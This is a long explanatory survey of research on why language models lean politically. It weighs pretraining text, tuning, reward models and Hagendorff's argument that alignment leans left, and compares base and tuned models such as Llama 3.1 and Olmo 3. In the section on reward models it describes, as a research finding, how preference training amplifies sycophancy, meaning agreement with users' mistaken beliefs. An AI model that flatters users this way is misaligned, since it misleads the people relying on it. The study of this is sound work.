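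*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 topics in C4, an older web collection that Google used for its T5 and PaLM models. C4 contains a disproportionate amount of Wikipedia, patents and American news such as the New York Times, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). To counter classifier bias, the study of C4's slant used a language model to label each document from several assigned points of view, which combined left or right with support for or opposition to the policy. C4 leaned clearly left on social and cultural topics such as abortion and gay rights, but was fairly balanced on economics.

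This differs somewhat from RefinedWeb, where opposition to free-market policies was nearly as strong as support for liberal social policies. The topics and labelling methods also differ, so the different results may not come from differences in the text.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, an AI vendor's summary of the study, reports a correlation between C4's stances and a model's answers of 0.56 for the small Llama 3.2 model (p = 0.030) and 0.40 for the small Gemma 3 model (p = 0.137, not significant). Neither model's developer has published its training data, so C4 is only a proxy for it.

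### Pretraining or tuning?

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show which stage of training produced a model's lean. Olmo 3's pretraining text, example answers and preference pairs lean the same way on all eight issues, so a tuned model that matches one of them will match the other two.

Before tuning, Olmo 3's base version already leaned in the same direction as the final model, so tuning can't be the only source of the lean. Ceron and colleagues conclude that pretraining had already established the match between data and model. That seems right for the direction of the lean, but its strength is harder to judge. Base models answer inconsistently, which pulls their scores towards zero, so a stronger stance after tuning needn't mean that the model learned new opinions.

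Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between Olmo's answers and its tuning data. This is weak evidence that tuning doesn't matter, because the example answers in the tuning data included relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases, and the preference data for only 10.

Results differ in studies of other subjects. Bladon and Bent found that most base models were close to neutral in disputes between countries and that clear preferences appeared only after tuning. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) found that many models were more accurate about economic cause and effect when the truth favoured government intervention than when it favoured the market. A comparison of base and tuned versions suggested that this tendency may begin in pretraining and grow during alignment. Models may pick up views on welfare or abortion from the web, where people argue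 about them constantly, and views on invented border incidents mainly from tuning.

### Changing the training text

Evidence that partisan training text can make a model lean politically goes back to Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They collected left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from both news sites and Reddit, then continued the pretraining of two early models on each of the six collections. The later experiment with scripted Chinese news used the same basic design. They then scored the models on the Political Compass Test, which runs from −10 (left or liberal) to +10 (right or conservative) on an economic and a social scale.

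Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved the model RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa by 1.60 points on the social scale, and news text moved it by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text didn't push RoBERTa to the extremes.

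As in the Chinese experiment, the added text must have caused the differences between the versions. But the two models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, are very small by current standards and had no alignment tuning. RoBERTa couldn't write an answer, so Feng and colleagues had it fill in a blank with a word such as "agree" or "oppose". The experiment shows that partisan text can shift a model's political lean, but not how much of Olmo 3's lean comes from having 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

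The best way to find out would be to pretrain the same model several times on different mixtures. Such models already exist, but so far researchers have used them to study stereotypes, not politics. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, compared 25 small models that differ only in their pretraining data. They gave each model pairs of sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent, and recorded how often the model assigned the stereotyped sentence the higher probability. A score of 50% means no preference.

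Changing the data had modest and rather unpredictable effects. On two tests, leaving out Reddit brought the scores for gender closer to 50% but moved the scores for race in opposite directions. On one test, models trained on just one of two web collections scored 60.97% and 61.92%. A model trained on a mixture of the two, with three quarters from the second, scored 63.49%. Yahia and colleagues also followed a small Olmo 2 model through training. Its stereotypes appeared within roughly the first 7% of pretraining and changed little afterwards, including during tuning.

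Political opinions may behave differently from stereotypes, since a stereotype can come from which words appear together, while a position on taxes usually takes a whole argument. If they behave similarly, removing half of the left-leaning documents from a training set might not remove half of the model's lean. A comparison of two Olmo generations also suggests that a model's lean isn't proportional to that of its training data. Ceron and colleagues found 2.75 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in Olmo 2's main pretraining set and 11.8 in its example answers. Both ratios are well above those for Olmo 3, yet the two models' stances were very similar.

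## Llama 3.1 before and after alignment tuning

Meta released both a base and a tuned version of Llama 3.1 in 2024, but did not release the text it trained them on. Because the two versions share their pretraining, any difference in what they write about abortion, for example, must come from tuning.

Base models are poor at answering questions, which weakens the comparison. Given a question about regulating corporations, a base model might write three more questions, as if completing a questionnaire. If a researcher makes it pick an answer, the choice may be close to random, and random answers to a political test tend to average out near the centre.

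### Early comparisons

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They recorded the probability that a model gave each answer, then compared these probabilities with the shares of people in 60 demographic groups who had chosen it. When a question has N answers in order, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", the score is

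alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

The distance is the average number of steps that answers would have to move to turn one set of proportions into the other. A score of 1 means the model's answers match the group's exactly.

| Political group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (tuned model) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
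| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The base Llama 3.1 model was closest to moderates, and the tuned model was closest to liberals. By income, the closest group changed from people earning under $30,000 to those earning over $100,000. But the tuned model was further than the base model from every group, including liberals, though the gap grew least for them.

This happened because text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99% of the probability on a single answer, while real liberals disagree with one another. Suppose, for example, that 70% of liberals and 30% of conservatives answer yes to a yes-or-no question.

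| Model's answers | Alignment with liberals | Alignment with conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Yes half the time | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Always yes | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A model that answers at random is more aligned with liberals than one that always gives the liberal majority's answer. Random answers are also equally close to liberals and conservatives, so a base model that often guessed would look moderate whatever it had learned from its training text.

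AI21's tuned model stayed closest to moderates, which suggests that tuning doesn't have to produce a liberal pattern. Santurkar and colleagues had to classify the models from the companies' incomplete descriptions, and they warn that some of their base models may have been tuned.

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) had each model vote 100 times for either Joe Biden or Donald Trump. The tuned version of Mixtral chose Biden every time, and the base version chose him 47 times. Tuning may have moved Mixtral far to the left, but 47 out of 100 is also about what random choice would produce. The base version of Llama 3 had a different problem, because the order of the two names affected its vote.

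Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models and five base models. Most of the tests placed the chat models left of centre. On the Political Compass Test, they averaged −3.69 on the economic scale and −4.19 on the social scale. The Nolan Test was an exception and classified most of them as centrist. The base models scored close to the centre, but so did answers picked at random.

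On average, 42% of the base models' responses were invalid, compared with 11% of the chat models'. The base models' valid responses were also hard to interpret. An automated classifier matched responses to the tests' permitted answers, and when Rozado checked a sample by hand, his judgments agreed with the classifier's on 93% of the chat models' responses but only 56% of the base models'.

Rozado therefore calls the results for base models inconclusive. Like Bladon and Bent, Rozado accepts that pretraining might create a lean that becomes visible only after tuning. Later evidence gives this some support. Base models leaned mildly left in Rozado's 2025 tests of free text, and the base version of Olmo 3 leaned the same way as its final version.

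### Completing 84 sentences

Tam gave both versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in its family, 84 unfinished sentences rather than a questionnaire, because completing text suits base models better. Some of the sentences concerned political disputes, historical events or science, and others had no obvious connection to politics.

| Beginning of the sentence | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
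| "Abortion access in America should be" | "a right, not a privilege" | Calls the topic "complex and sensitive" and sets out arguments for and against |
| "Medicare for All would" | "be a disaster for the American people" | Describes the proposal for universal health coverage |
| "The Heritage Foundation promotes" | Praises free enterprise and limited government in the Foundation's own voice | Introduces it as "a conservative think tank" and lists its positions |
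| "The ACLU fights for" | "the rights of all people", continuing with "we" | Lists the civil liberties group's main issues |
| "The best way to cook a steak is" | Sear it, then finish it in the oven | Says it is a matter of preference and lists methods |

The base model's text was politically slanted, but not always in the same direction. The model probably continued each sentence as its typical author would. A page that says what the Heritage Foundation promotes may well come from the Foundation, and the phrase "Medicare for All would" probably appears in many attacks on the policy. With a different list of prompts, the base model might have looked much more liberal or much more conservative. After tuning, the model continued every political prompt in the style of an impartial explainer.

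### What the partisan score measures

Tam also compared the numbers the two versions use internally to represent a text, as Yu and colleagues did for moral foundations. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 of these numbers. Tam ran the tuned model on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and looked for weights that would separate Republicans' tweets from Democrats'. The partisan score is the sum of the numbers, each multiplied by its weight. With only two numbers, 0.4 and 0.3, and weights of 0.5 and −0.2, the score would be 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14.

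A positive score means the model's internal state resembles its state when it reads a Republican's tweet, and a negative score means it resembles its state when it reads a Democrat's. A randomly chosen Republican tweet has about a 93.5% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Tam then calculated scores for the 84 prompts.

| Partisan score | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
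| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 0.235 | 0.07 |

The spread of scores across prompts fell by about 70% after alignment tuning. The base model scored highest on the Heritage Foundation prompt, which accounts for more than a quarter of that model's variance. Without that prompt, the base model's spread would be about 0.20, still nearly three times the tuned model's.

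These scores describe the model's internal state when it receives a prompt. Zero isn't a neutral point on this scale, and a positive score doesn't mean that the model will write something right-wing. The tuned model's average of 0.169 is higher than the 0.080 average for Republicans' tweets, yet Tam found the model's text balanced. Tam attributes about a fifth of the 0.169 to formal, list-like writing, which was more common in the Republicans' tweets. About two thirds is a constant of 0.114, which Tam interprets as the position of congressional tweets in general. This interpretation is puzzling because the constant is higher than the average for either party's tweets.

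A more serious problem with comparing the two versions is that Tam calibrated the weights on the tuned model alone, and warns in a footnote that the base model's scores should not be read as partisan. Tuning can change what the internal numbers represent, so weights that detect party in one version may detect something else in the other. The base model's scores did fit its text in some striking cases. The Heritage Foundation prompt scored highest, and the prompts about abortion and the ACLU scored near the bottom. But Tam gives no figure for how well the scores matched the text across all 84 prompts.

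The fall from 0.235 to 0.07 therefore shows that the tuned model's internal states were more alike along this one direction, not that 70% of their partisan content disappeared. Part of the change might come from formatting. If the tuned model received its prompts in chat format, the identical markers around every message would probably make its internal states more alike. Tam could address the calibration problem by fitting a second set of weights to the base model.

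### Partisan knowledge after tuning

Tam concludes that tuning produces balanced text without removing the partisan structure inside the model. The tweets support the claim that this structure remains, because the tuned model's internal numbers separate the parties too well for tuning to have erased the distinction. When Tam altered the models' internal states directly, changes that made the base model's text partisan left the tuned model's text balanced. In Tam's earlier work, however, a different change had made the tuned model partisan too.

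Tuning is unlikely to have removed this knowledge, because a model can't summarise both sides of the abortion debate unless it knows what each side argues. As with the moral foundations, a model can recognise one side's language without favouring it, so the hidden structure isn't evidence of a hidden bias. Without a score calibrated on the base model, Tam can't tell whether tuning rearranged the structure or left it unchanged.

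Tam worries that the neutrality may be fragile, because a model that infers a user's politics during a conversation might return to writing partisan text. The concern is reasonable, but the 84 prompts don't test it because they give no information about the user.

The results also come from one small model. Tam notes that developers use different raters and training methods, and that Grok, for example, might be quite different internally. Meta tuned Llama 3.1 with example answers and direct preference optimisation, without reinforcement learning. A newer and much larger model could have had several additional kinds of training.

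### Does forced choice explain the left lean?

Tam also concludes that the left lean in many earlier studies may be an artefact of forced-choice questionnaires. A model that would normally present both sides has to choose one, and the answers it defaults to happen to be ones the test counts as progressive.

This is plausible for some results, but Tam didn't give the same model a questionnaire, so the study doesn't test the explanation directly. The claim that all 84 of the tuned model's completions were neutral also seems to be Tam's own reading, without independent raters, and some readers might disagree. For example, the tuned model describes federal diversity programmes as "designed to promote diversity, equity, and inclusion". That takes no position on them, but it is how a supporter would describe their purpose, whereas an opponent might have started with race-based preferences.

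Tests of free text also count against the explanation. In the news articles that Trhlik and Stenetorp collected, the tuned version of Llama 2, the predecessor of Llama 3, leaned clearly left even though it didn't have to choose an answer. When the request didn't mention a political side, articles about politics shifted further left than those on any other topic. The American raters in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study also judged written answers, and they perceived most companies' models as left-leaning.

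A newer study, *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026), gave models a neutral option. The researchers collected 4,600 posts on X by about 200 politicians from 23 countries. For each post, a model answered five differently worded questions about its own position, choosing support, oppose, neutral or not sure. The researchers compared the base and tuned versions of three models, including Llama 3.1 8B.

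| Model | Neutral answers, base version | Neutral answers, tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% |

Tuning made all three models more likely to choose neutral, which fits Tam's account and extends it to two other developers. The size of the increase is less certain because neutral came third in every prompt, so a base model that never chooses it might be following the order of the options.

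The tuned Llama model chose neutral in about one answer in nine, yet the same model wrote balanced text on every political prompt in Tam's study, so the format makes a big difference. The lack of a neutral option can't fully explain that difference, because here the model had one and seldom used it. Asking a model for its own position may be enough to make it take a side.

Most models in the study's main set supported posts by Democrats more than posts by Republicans, even though they could choose a neutral answer. But the posts weren't matched for subject or tone, so a model may have opposed a post because of an insult rather than the policy behind it.

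Osman and colleagues also had models write replies to the posts. Among 1,460 cases in which the tuned Gemma model had given at least four matching answers to the five questions, its written reply took the same position in only 59.8%. A questionnaire can therefore be a poor guide to what a model writes, as Tam argues, but a mismatch doesn't show that the written text is neutral.

### Where the neutral style comes from

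*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether tuning makes models neutral largely regardless of which example answers a developer uses. The researchers tuned the same base models on two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and ChatGPT, and Alpaca contains artificial examples that teach a model to follow instructions. They then asked the models 550 open questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

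On immigration, tuning a small Llama 3 model on WildChat raised the average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and this change was nearly complete after 9% of the training. Tuning the same model on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The datasets differed in the same way, as 72.3% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

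Llama 3.1 therefore probably learned the neutral style in Tam's results from Meta's tuning data, and it could have learned to take sides from different data. Tuning data can have this effect without anyone intending it. For example, WildChat's answers are probably neutral because a ChatGPT model wrote them.

Bhatia and colleagues also measured the two stages of tuning separately. They report that preference training on two standard datasets changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions. Some effects were larger than this suggests. On climate change, one method raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27, more than Alpaca's effect on immigration. Preference training can clearly shift a model's stance if the pairs differ politically. When the researchers wrote pairs that took opposite sides and marked the supportive answer as preferred,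 direct preference optimisation raised support on immigration by 0.53.

### Tuning on party answers and on sports teams

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the political content of the tuning data exactly. They used 200 of the Pew survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers. They tuned base models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on mixtures with anywhere from 0% to 100% Democratic answers, and measured the result as

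agreement = D / (D + R)

D is the number of Democratic answers the model gave, and R is the number of Republican answers. A model with 80 Democratic answers and 20 Republican ones scores 0.8.

The models' answers leaned the same way as the training mixture, but more strongly. For instance, when 70% of the answers in the data were Democratic, a model's agreement with Democrats tended to be above 0.7 on reworded versions of the training questions. On political questions outside the training data, the models shifted in the same direction, but less. A modest imbalance in political examples can become a larger one in the model's answers, at least when the examples are all survey questions, which are rare in ordinary tuning data.

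Tuning can also change a model's political answers when the tuning data contain no politics. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, took Qwen 2.5 32B, which Alibaba had already tuned, and trained two copies on about 100 examples each. Every example asked for the model's favourite sports team. One copy learned to name teams from coastal states, and the other learned to name teams from the South. Terry expected the first copy to become more liberal and the second more conservative.

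Terry then asked for ratings from 0 to 9 on nine political subjects. Before the extra training, the model put at least 95% of the probability on a single number for eight of them. Afterwards, both copies spread their answers much more widely. The original model almost always gave gay marriage a 9, but both copies occasionally gave it a 1. The copies often rated support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 0, while the original rated it at 5. They also became more favourable to gun rights, a conservative position, and to abortion, a liberal one.

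The two copies resembled each other, and neither moved clearly left or right, so they don't seem to have picked up the politics of the regions whose teams they learned to name. Terry suggests that they may have learned to express opinions, which the original model usually denied having. The training may also have made them less coherent. When asked to explain a rating of 1 for gay marriage, the southern copy sometimes defended the rating and sometimes replied, "My response should have been a 9". The coastal copy explained one of its ratings for abortion with "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Each set of examples paired the same question with different answers, which alone could have taught the models to vary their replies.

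Terry's comparison starts from a tuned model, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer first turns a base model into an assistant. It does show that a change in political answers after tuning doesn't prove the tuning data had political content. Researchers who find such a change still have to examine the data, or vary it as Liu and colleagues did, before attributing the change to the opinions of the people who wrote the data. But the sports training made the models erratic, not left-wing, so a side effect of this kind is a poor explanation for the left-wing lean that so many companies' chatbots share.

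## Reward models and the argument that alignment leans left

Preference training could more plausibly explain why so many companies' chatbots share a lean, because developers use similar methods to teach models which answers are good. Many use a reward model, which scores answers in place of human raters. If the reward model scores one political side's answers slightly higher, tuning can turn that small difference into a slant.

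### How a small preference grows

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. The developer alters it so that it reads a question and an answer and produces a single number, the reward, instead of more text. It learns from pairs of answers to the same question, each labelled with the one a rater preferred. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, converts two rewards into a probability:

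P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards, and e is about 2.718. The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and 55% when A's reward is 0.2 higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

Suppose raters choose the more gently worded of two answers 55% of the time. The reward model will learn to score gentle answers about 0.2 higher, other things being equal. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the formula for what happens to the chatbot if tuning then works perfectly:

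new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

β is how hard the developer pushes the chatbot towards high rewards, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 100%. Each unit of β multiplies the odds of a gentle answer by 55/45, or about 1.22.

| β | Gentle answers, starting from 50% | Gentle answers, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 73% | 2.7% |
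| 10 | 88% | 7% |
| 20 | 98% | 36% |

The chatbot can end up far more consistent than the raters were. It changes less if it rarely wrote gentle answers before tuning, because this kind of tuning only changes how likely it is to give answers it could already give.

A preference for gentle wording can also shift the political slant of a model's answers. Suppose 60% of gentle answers about unemployment benefits favour raising them, compared with 40% of blunt ones. Before tuning, with equal numbers of each, half of all answers favour a rise. If raters prefer gentle answers by 55 to 45, tuning at β = 10 makes 88% of answers gentle, and the share favouring a rise becomes 0.88 × 60% + 0.12 × 40%, or about 58%. If the raters had instead preferred answers in favour of a rise by 55 to 45, that share would have reached 88%.

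Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, but their mathematics applies to any feature of an answer. They also show that under strong optimisation, a few answers with exceptionally high rewards can affect the outcome more than the average reward of the rest. Either way, optimisation amplifies a preference that is already in the rewards, so the reward model is a sensible place to look for one.

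### Scores for left-leaning and right-leaning statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three open reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences. They used 13,855 pairs of short political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The gap was wider in the larger models, but the three also differed in training data and methods.

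Raters may prefer an answer because it is useful, polite or correct, so this result doesn't show which of these qualities is responsible. To isolate correctness, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They started from three sizes of Pythia and used four datasets, which covered school science, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions, and simple facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini. One question is what happens if you say "Bloody Mary" three times in front of a mirror, and the true answer is that you will see your reflection.

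The researchers first removed the political content they could find, including 35 science questions about climate change. This was about 2% of the dataset on misconceptions and less than 1% of the others. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher on average. The 12 results are not independent, because they all used Pythia and the same political statements.

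The gaps on individual topics don't fit very well with one possible reading of the result, that the facts favour the left. Each figure below is the regression's baseline gap of −0.050 plus the adjustment for that topic. A negative number means that left-leaning statements scored higher.

| Topic | Gap in the models trained on truthfulness |
|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.232 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.124 |
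| Renewable energy | −0.111 |
| Climate change | −0.066 |
| Healthcare | +0.017 |
| Taxation | +0.031 |
| Death penalty | +0.151 |

If scientific accuracy explained the left lean, climate change should show one of the largest gaps between left and right statements. The gap for labour unions is more than three times as large as the one for climate change, yet whether unions deserve support is mostly not a question of fact. Training on truth also seems unlikely to explain why a model would score the right's statements on the death penalty higher than the left's.

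### How the paired statements were written

GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements in batches of 50 pairs. Fulay and colleagues write that they told it to keep the two sides as similar as possible in style and length, but the prompt in their appendix contains only a request for left-leaning and right-leaning pairs with their topics.

The published examples are unevenly matched, and few conservatives would make their case the way the right-leaning statements do. On family leave, the left-leaning statement is that the law should require it "to support working parents", while the right-leaning one would leave it to employers and gives no reason. On public transport, the left-leaning statement is that it should be affordable, to reduce traffic and pollution, while the right-leaning one is that investment should be minimised and people should rely on private vehicles.

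Fulay and colleagues checked the statements' political labels. Two of them read random samples and found no statements mislabeled. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, rated the left-leaning statements 81% likely to be liberal on average, and the right-leaning ones 65% likely to be conservative. So the labels are mostly right, but the right-leaning statements are less typical of their side. These checks don't show whether the two sides' statements are equally polite or equally well argued.

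This could explain much of the gap in the ordinary reward models. Raters tend to like answers that sound considerate and give reasons, and a reward model that learned this would score many of the left-leaning statements higher regardless of the policy they proposed. It might also explain why the gap reverses on taxation, since the right's economic positions are easy to phrase positively. In the example on regulation, the right-leaning statement promises "innovation and economic growth".

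It is harder to see how wording would affect the models trained on truth. Many of the false statements deny or restrict something, such as "Usain Bolt is incapable of competing in sports", so a model might learn to give restrictive claims lower scores. It might then also give a lower score to the statement that marriage should only be between a man and a woman. Fulay and colleagues tested for such cues with a simple program that looks at sequences of up to three words. The program showed the same lean when trained on the facts from GPT-4 and Gemini, so wording may explain the lean for that dataset. With the other three datasets, its results had no clear relationship to those of the reward models. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a neural network can recognise a restrictive claim in many more wordings than this program can.

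The pairs would be better if conservatives wrote the right-leaning statements and liberals wrote the left-leaning ones. Other people could then rate every statement for politeness and strength of argument, and the researchers could compare the reward model scores of statements with similar ratings.

### Values that reward models inherit

The lean could also have come from Pythia itself, since its pretraining data lean left and a reward model starts with what its base model has learned.

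*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that values can carry over in this way. The researchers took ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They gave each model 54 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of them about the worst thing instead, and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. They then used psychologists' word lists to see which kinds of words ranked highest.

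Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement and independence higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. When one developer trained both kinds on the same preference data, the Llama-based model's top answer was a form of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based model's was a form of "Love". On the positive questions, Llama-based models also ranked words about the moral foundations of authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Neither pattern is clearly left or right, since each combines a foundation that liberals stress with at least one that conservatives stress.

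Christian and colleagues found the same contrast between achievement and relationships in the word probabilities of the Llama and Gemma models before any tuning. They then trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings. The gap between the two families was widest at the start, narrowed, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. With models based on Alibaba's Qwen, a gap remained after that many pairs. Another team's reward models still differed after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method may have helped preserve the gap.

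The training experiment started from versions of Llama and Gemma that their makers had already tuned, so it can't by itself separate the effects of pretraining from those of the companies' tuning. The claim about pretraining rests on the word probabilities. One-word answers are also very different from political arguments, since a model that ranks "Freedom" first could use the word to argue for gun rights or for abortion rights.

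The finding still complicates comparisons of base and tuned models. Suppose a base model has picked up a lean from its pretraining text but answers too inconsistently for the lean to show. The developer builds a reward model from it, which inherits the lean and scores one side's answers slightly higher. Tuning then makes the chatbot favour that side. A researcher who compared the model before and after tuning would attribute the lean to tuning, and perhaps to the raters, even if the raters had been even-handed.

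Fulay and colleagues' experiment could have a similar problem. They could check by training the same Pythia models on the same statements with the labels "true" and "false" assigned at random. If those reward models also scored left-leaning statements higher, training on truth would explain little of the left lean.

### Whose opinions the rewards match

A reward model that favours left-leaning statements might also match liberals' opinions most closely. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with Americans' answers to the Pew surveys that Santurkar and colleagues had used. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages to represent the model's opinion. For example, if a question had two possible answers, rewards of 1.2 and 1.0 would become 55% and 45%.

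The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. They also matched people with incomes under $30,000 relatively well, while people at either political extreme were among the weakest matches. How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model, but the order of the groups was similar across models. For political parties, the average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.83.

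This doesn't look like a liberal profile, although one of the seven, UltraRM, was also among the three that scored left-leaning statements higher. The measure of closeness may explain the difference. Like a base model that answers at random, a reward model that gives every answer a similar score will look closest to groups whose members disagree, and far from both committed liberals and committed conservatives.

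Elle also prompted the reward models to answer as a member of a particular group, but this had little effect and often made the match worse. Most of the data are from 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

### Hagendorff's argument

The studies so far treat a left lean as something that got into the model by accident. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that it is what successful alignment produces. The argument has four steps:

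1. Developers align models to be harmless, helpful and honest.
2. These aims rest on norms, chiefly avoiding harm, fairness and truthfulness.
3. Those norms are closer to left-wing than to right-wing positions.
4. A well-aligned model will therefore lean left.

Hagendorff concludes that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against alignment.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Hagendorff relies partly on moral foundations theory, in which liberals put most weight on care and fairness, and points out that AI companies' guidelines don't tell models to honour loyalty, authority or sanctity. Hagendorff also cites research in which left-led governments tend to reduce inequality and spend less on the military. On honesty, Hagendorff notes that denial of climate change and of vaccines' effectiveness is more common on the far right, so a truthful model will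 contradict that side more often.

*Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar view. The researchers asked seven chatbots to rank the five moral foundations, and all seven put care first and fairness second. They object to calling this "bias" because the word suggests prejudice, and the ranking may reflect a legitimate difference in judgement. Their evidence is fairly weak because it relies on the chatbots' descriptions of their own reasoning and even on the chatbots' estimates of what a typical American thinks.

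### Objections and replies

Developers have aims beyond those listed in the first step of Hagendorff's argument. OpenAI and Anthropic also test their models for political even-handedness, as described earlier. The argument depends on harmlessness and honesty and makes little use of helpfulness, which may work against a left lean. A helpful model writes a good speech for a conservative who asks for one, and most of the models in Anthropic's test helped both sides about equally. Hagendorff could reply that the argument concerns what models write by default. In support of this, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama, but not Grok, won more approval from the liberal side of an issue than from the conservative side.

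The second step makes harm and fairness sound more definite than they are. Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot shouldn't help build a bomb, but anyone applying a rule against hateful content has to decide whether harsh criticism of immigration counts as hateful. Hagendorff acknowledges that such rules carry liberal assumptions, and takes this as support for the argument. But if the slant comes from how a company interprets "harm", another company could interpret it differently, and the lean would not be inevitable.

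*Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (Womick, Kubin and colleagues, 2026) reports twelve studies in which both sides judged actions by the harm they seemed to cause but disagreed about who was vulnerable. Liberals tended to divide the world into vulnerable groups and their oppressors, while conservatives saw vulnerability as more individual and more evenly spread. An earlier version, *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, contrasts liberals' concern for Black Americans with conservatives' concern for police officers. If this is right, a model trained to avoid harm leans left only if its developer or raters have liberal views about who gets hurt.

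Fairness is just as open to dispute. A conservative may consider affirmative action unfair because it treats applicants differently by race. A newer moral foundations questionnaire replaces fairness with two concerns, equality and proportionality (people getting what they have earned). *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* lists proportionality with loyalty, authority and purity as concerns that conservatives are expected to endorse more. So training a model to be "fair" could shift it left or right.

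Hagendorff's best reply is that liberals and conservatives still differ on average. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (2012) found that liberals put more weight on harm and fairness than conservatives do, although people exaggerate the difference. That is enough to support the claim that harmless and honest systems tend to lean left, but not Hagendorff's stronger claim that they "must necessarily" do so.

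People can also share a value and disagree about policy. Two people who want to protect low-paid workers may disagree about raising the minimum wage, because one expects higher pay and the other expects employers to cut jobs. The aim of being harmless doesn't determine which of them is right, and a model may not need to choose. Gemini presented both sides in nearly all of its answers to the Washington Post's questions, and Tam found that tuning made Llama 3.1's text balanced. If such models count as aligned, they are counterexamples to Hagendorff's claim that alignment leans left. Calling them less aligned because they are balanced would make that claim true by definition.

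Hagendorff suggests that the lean comes from post-training rather than the pretraining text. But Rozado found that base models also give mostly left-leaning policy recommendations, though milder ones, so alignment is unlikely to be the only source. The argument is more convincing as an explanation of why companies with similar rules and raters get similar results than as a proof that no other result is possible.

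### When an accurate answer counts as slanted

Hagendorff's point about honesty is harder to answer than the one about harm. If a truthful answer agrees with one party, a test that compares it with public opinion may record a slant even though nothing is wrong with the answer. Whether that should count as slant depends on what the dispute is about.

Stray and colleagues distinguish questions of fact from questions of value. "Is climate change occurring?" is a question of fact. People's politics may influence their answers, but evidence settles it, and climate change is occurring. "Do you favor carbon taxes?" is largely a question of value, because two people could agree on exactly how much a tax would cut emissions and raise fuel bills and still disagree about whether the cut is worth the cost.

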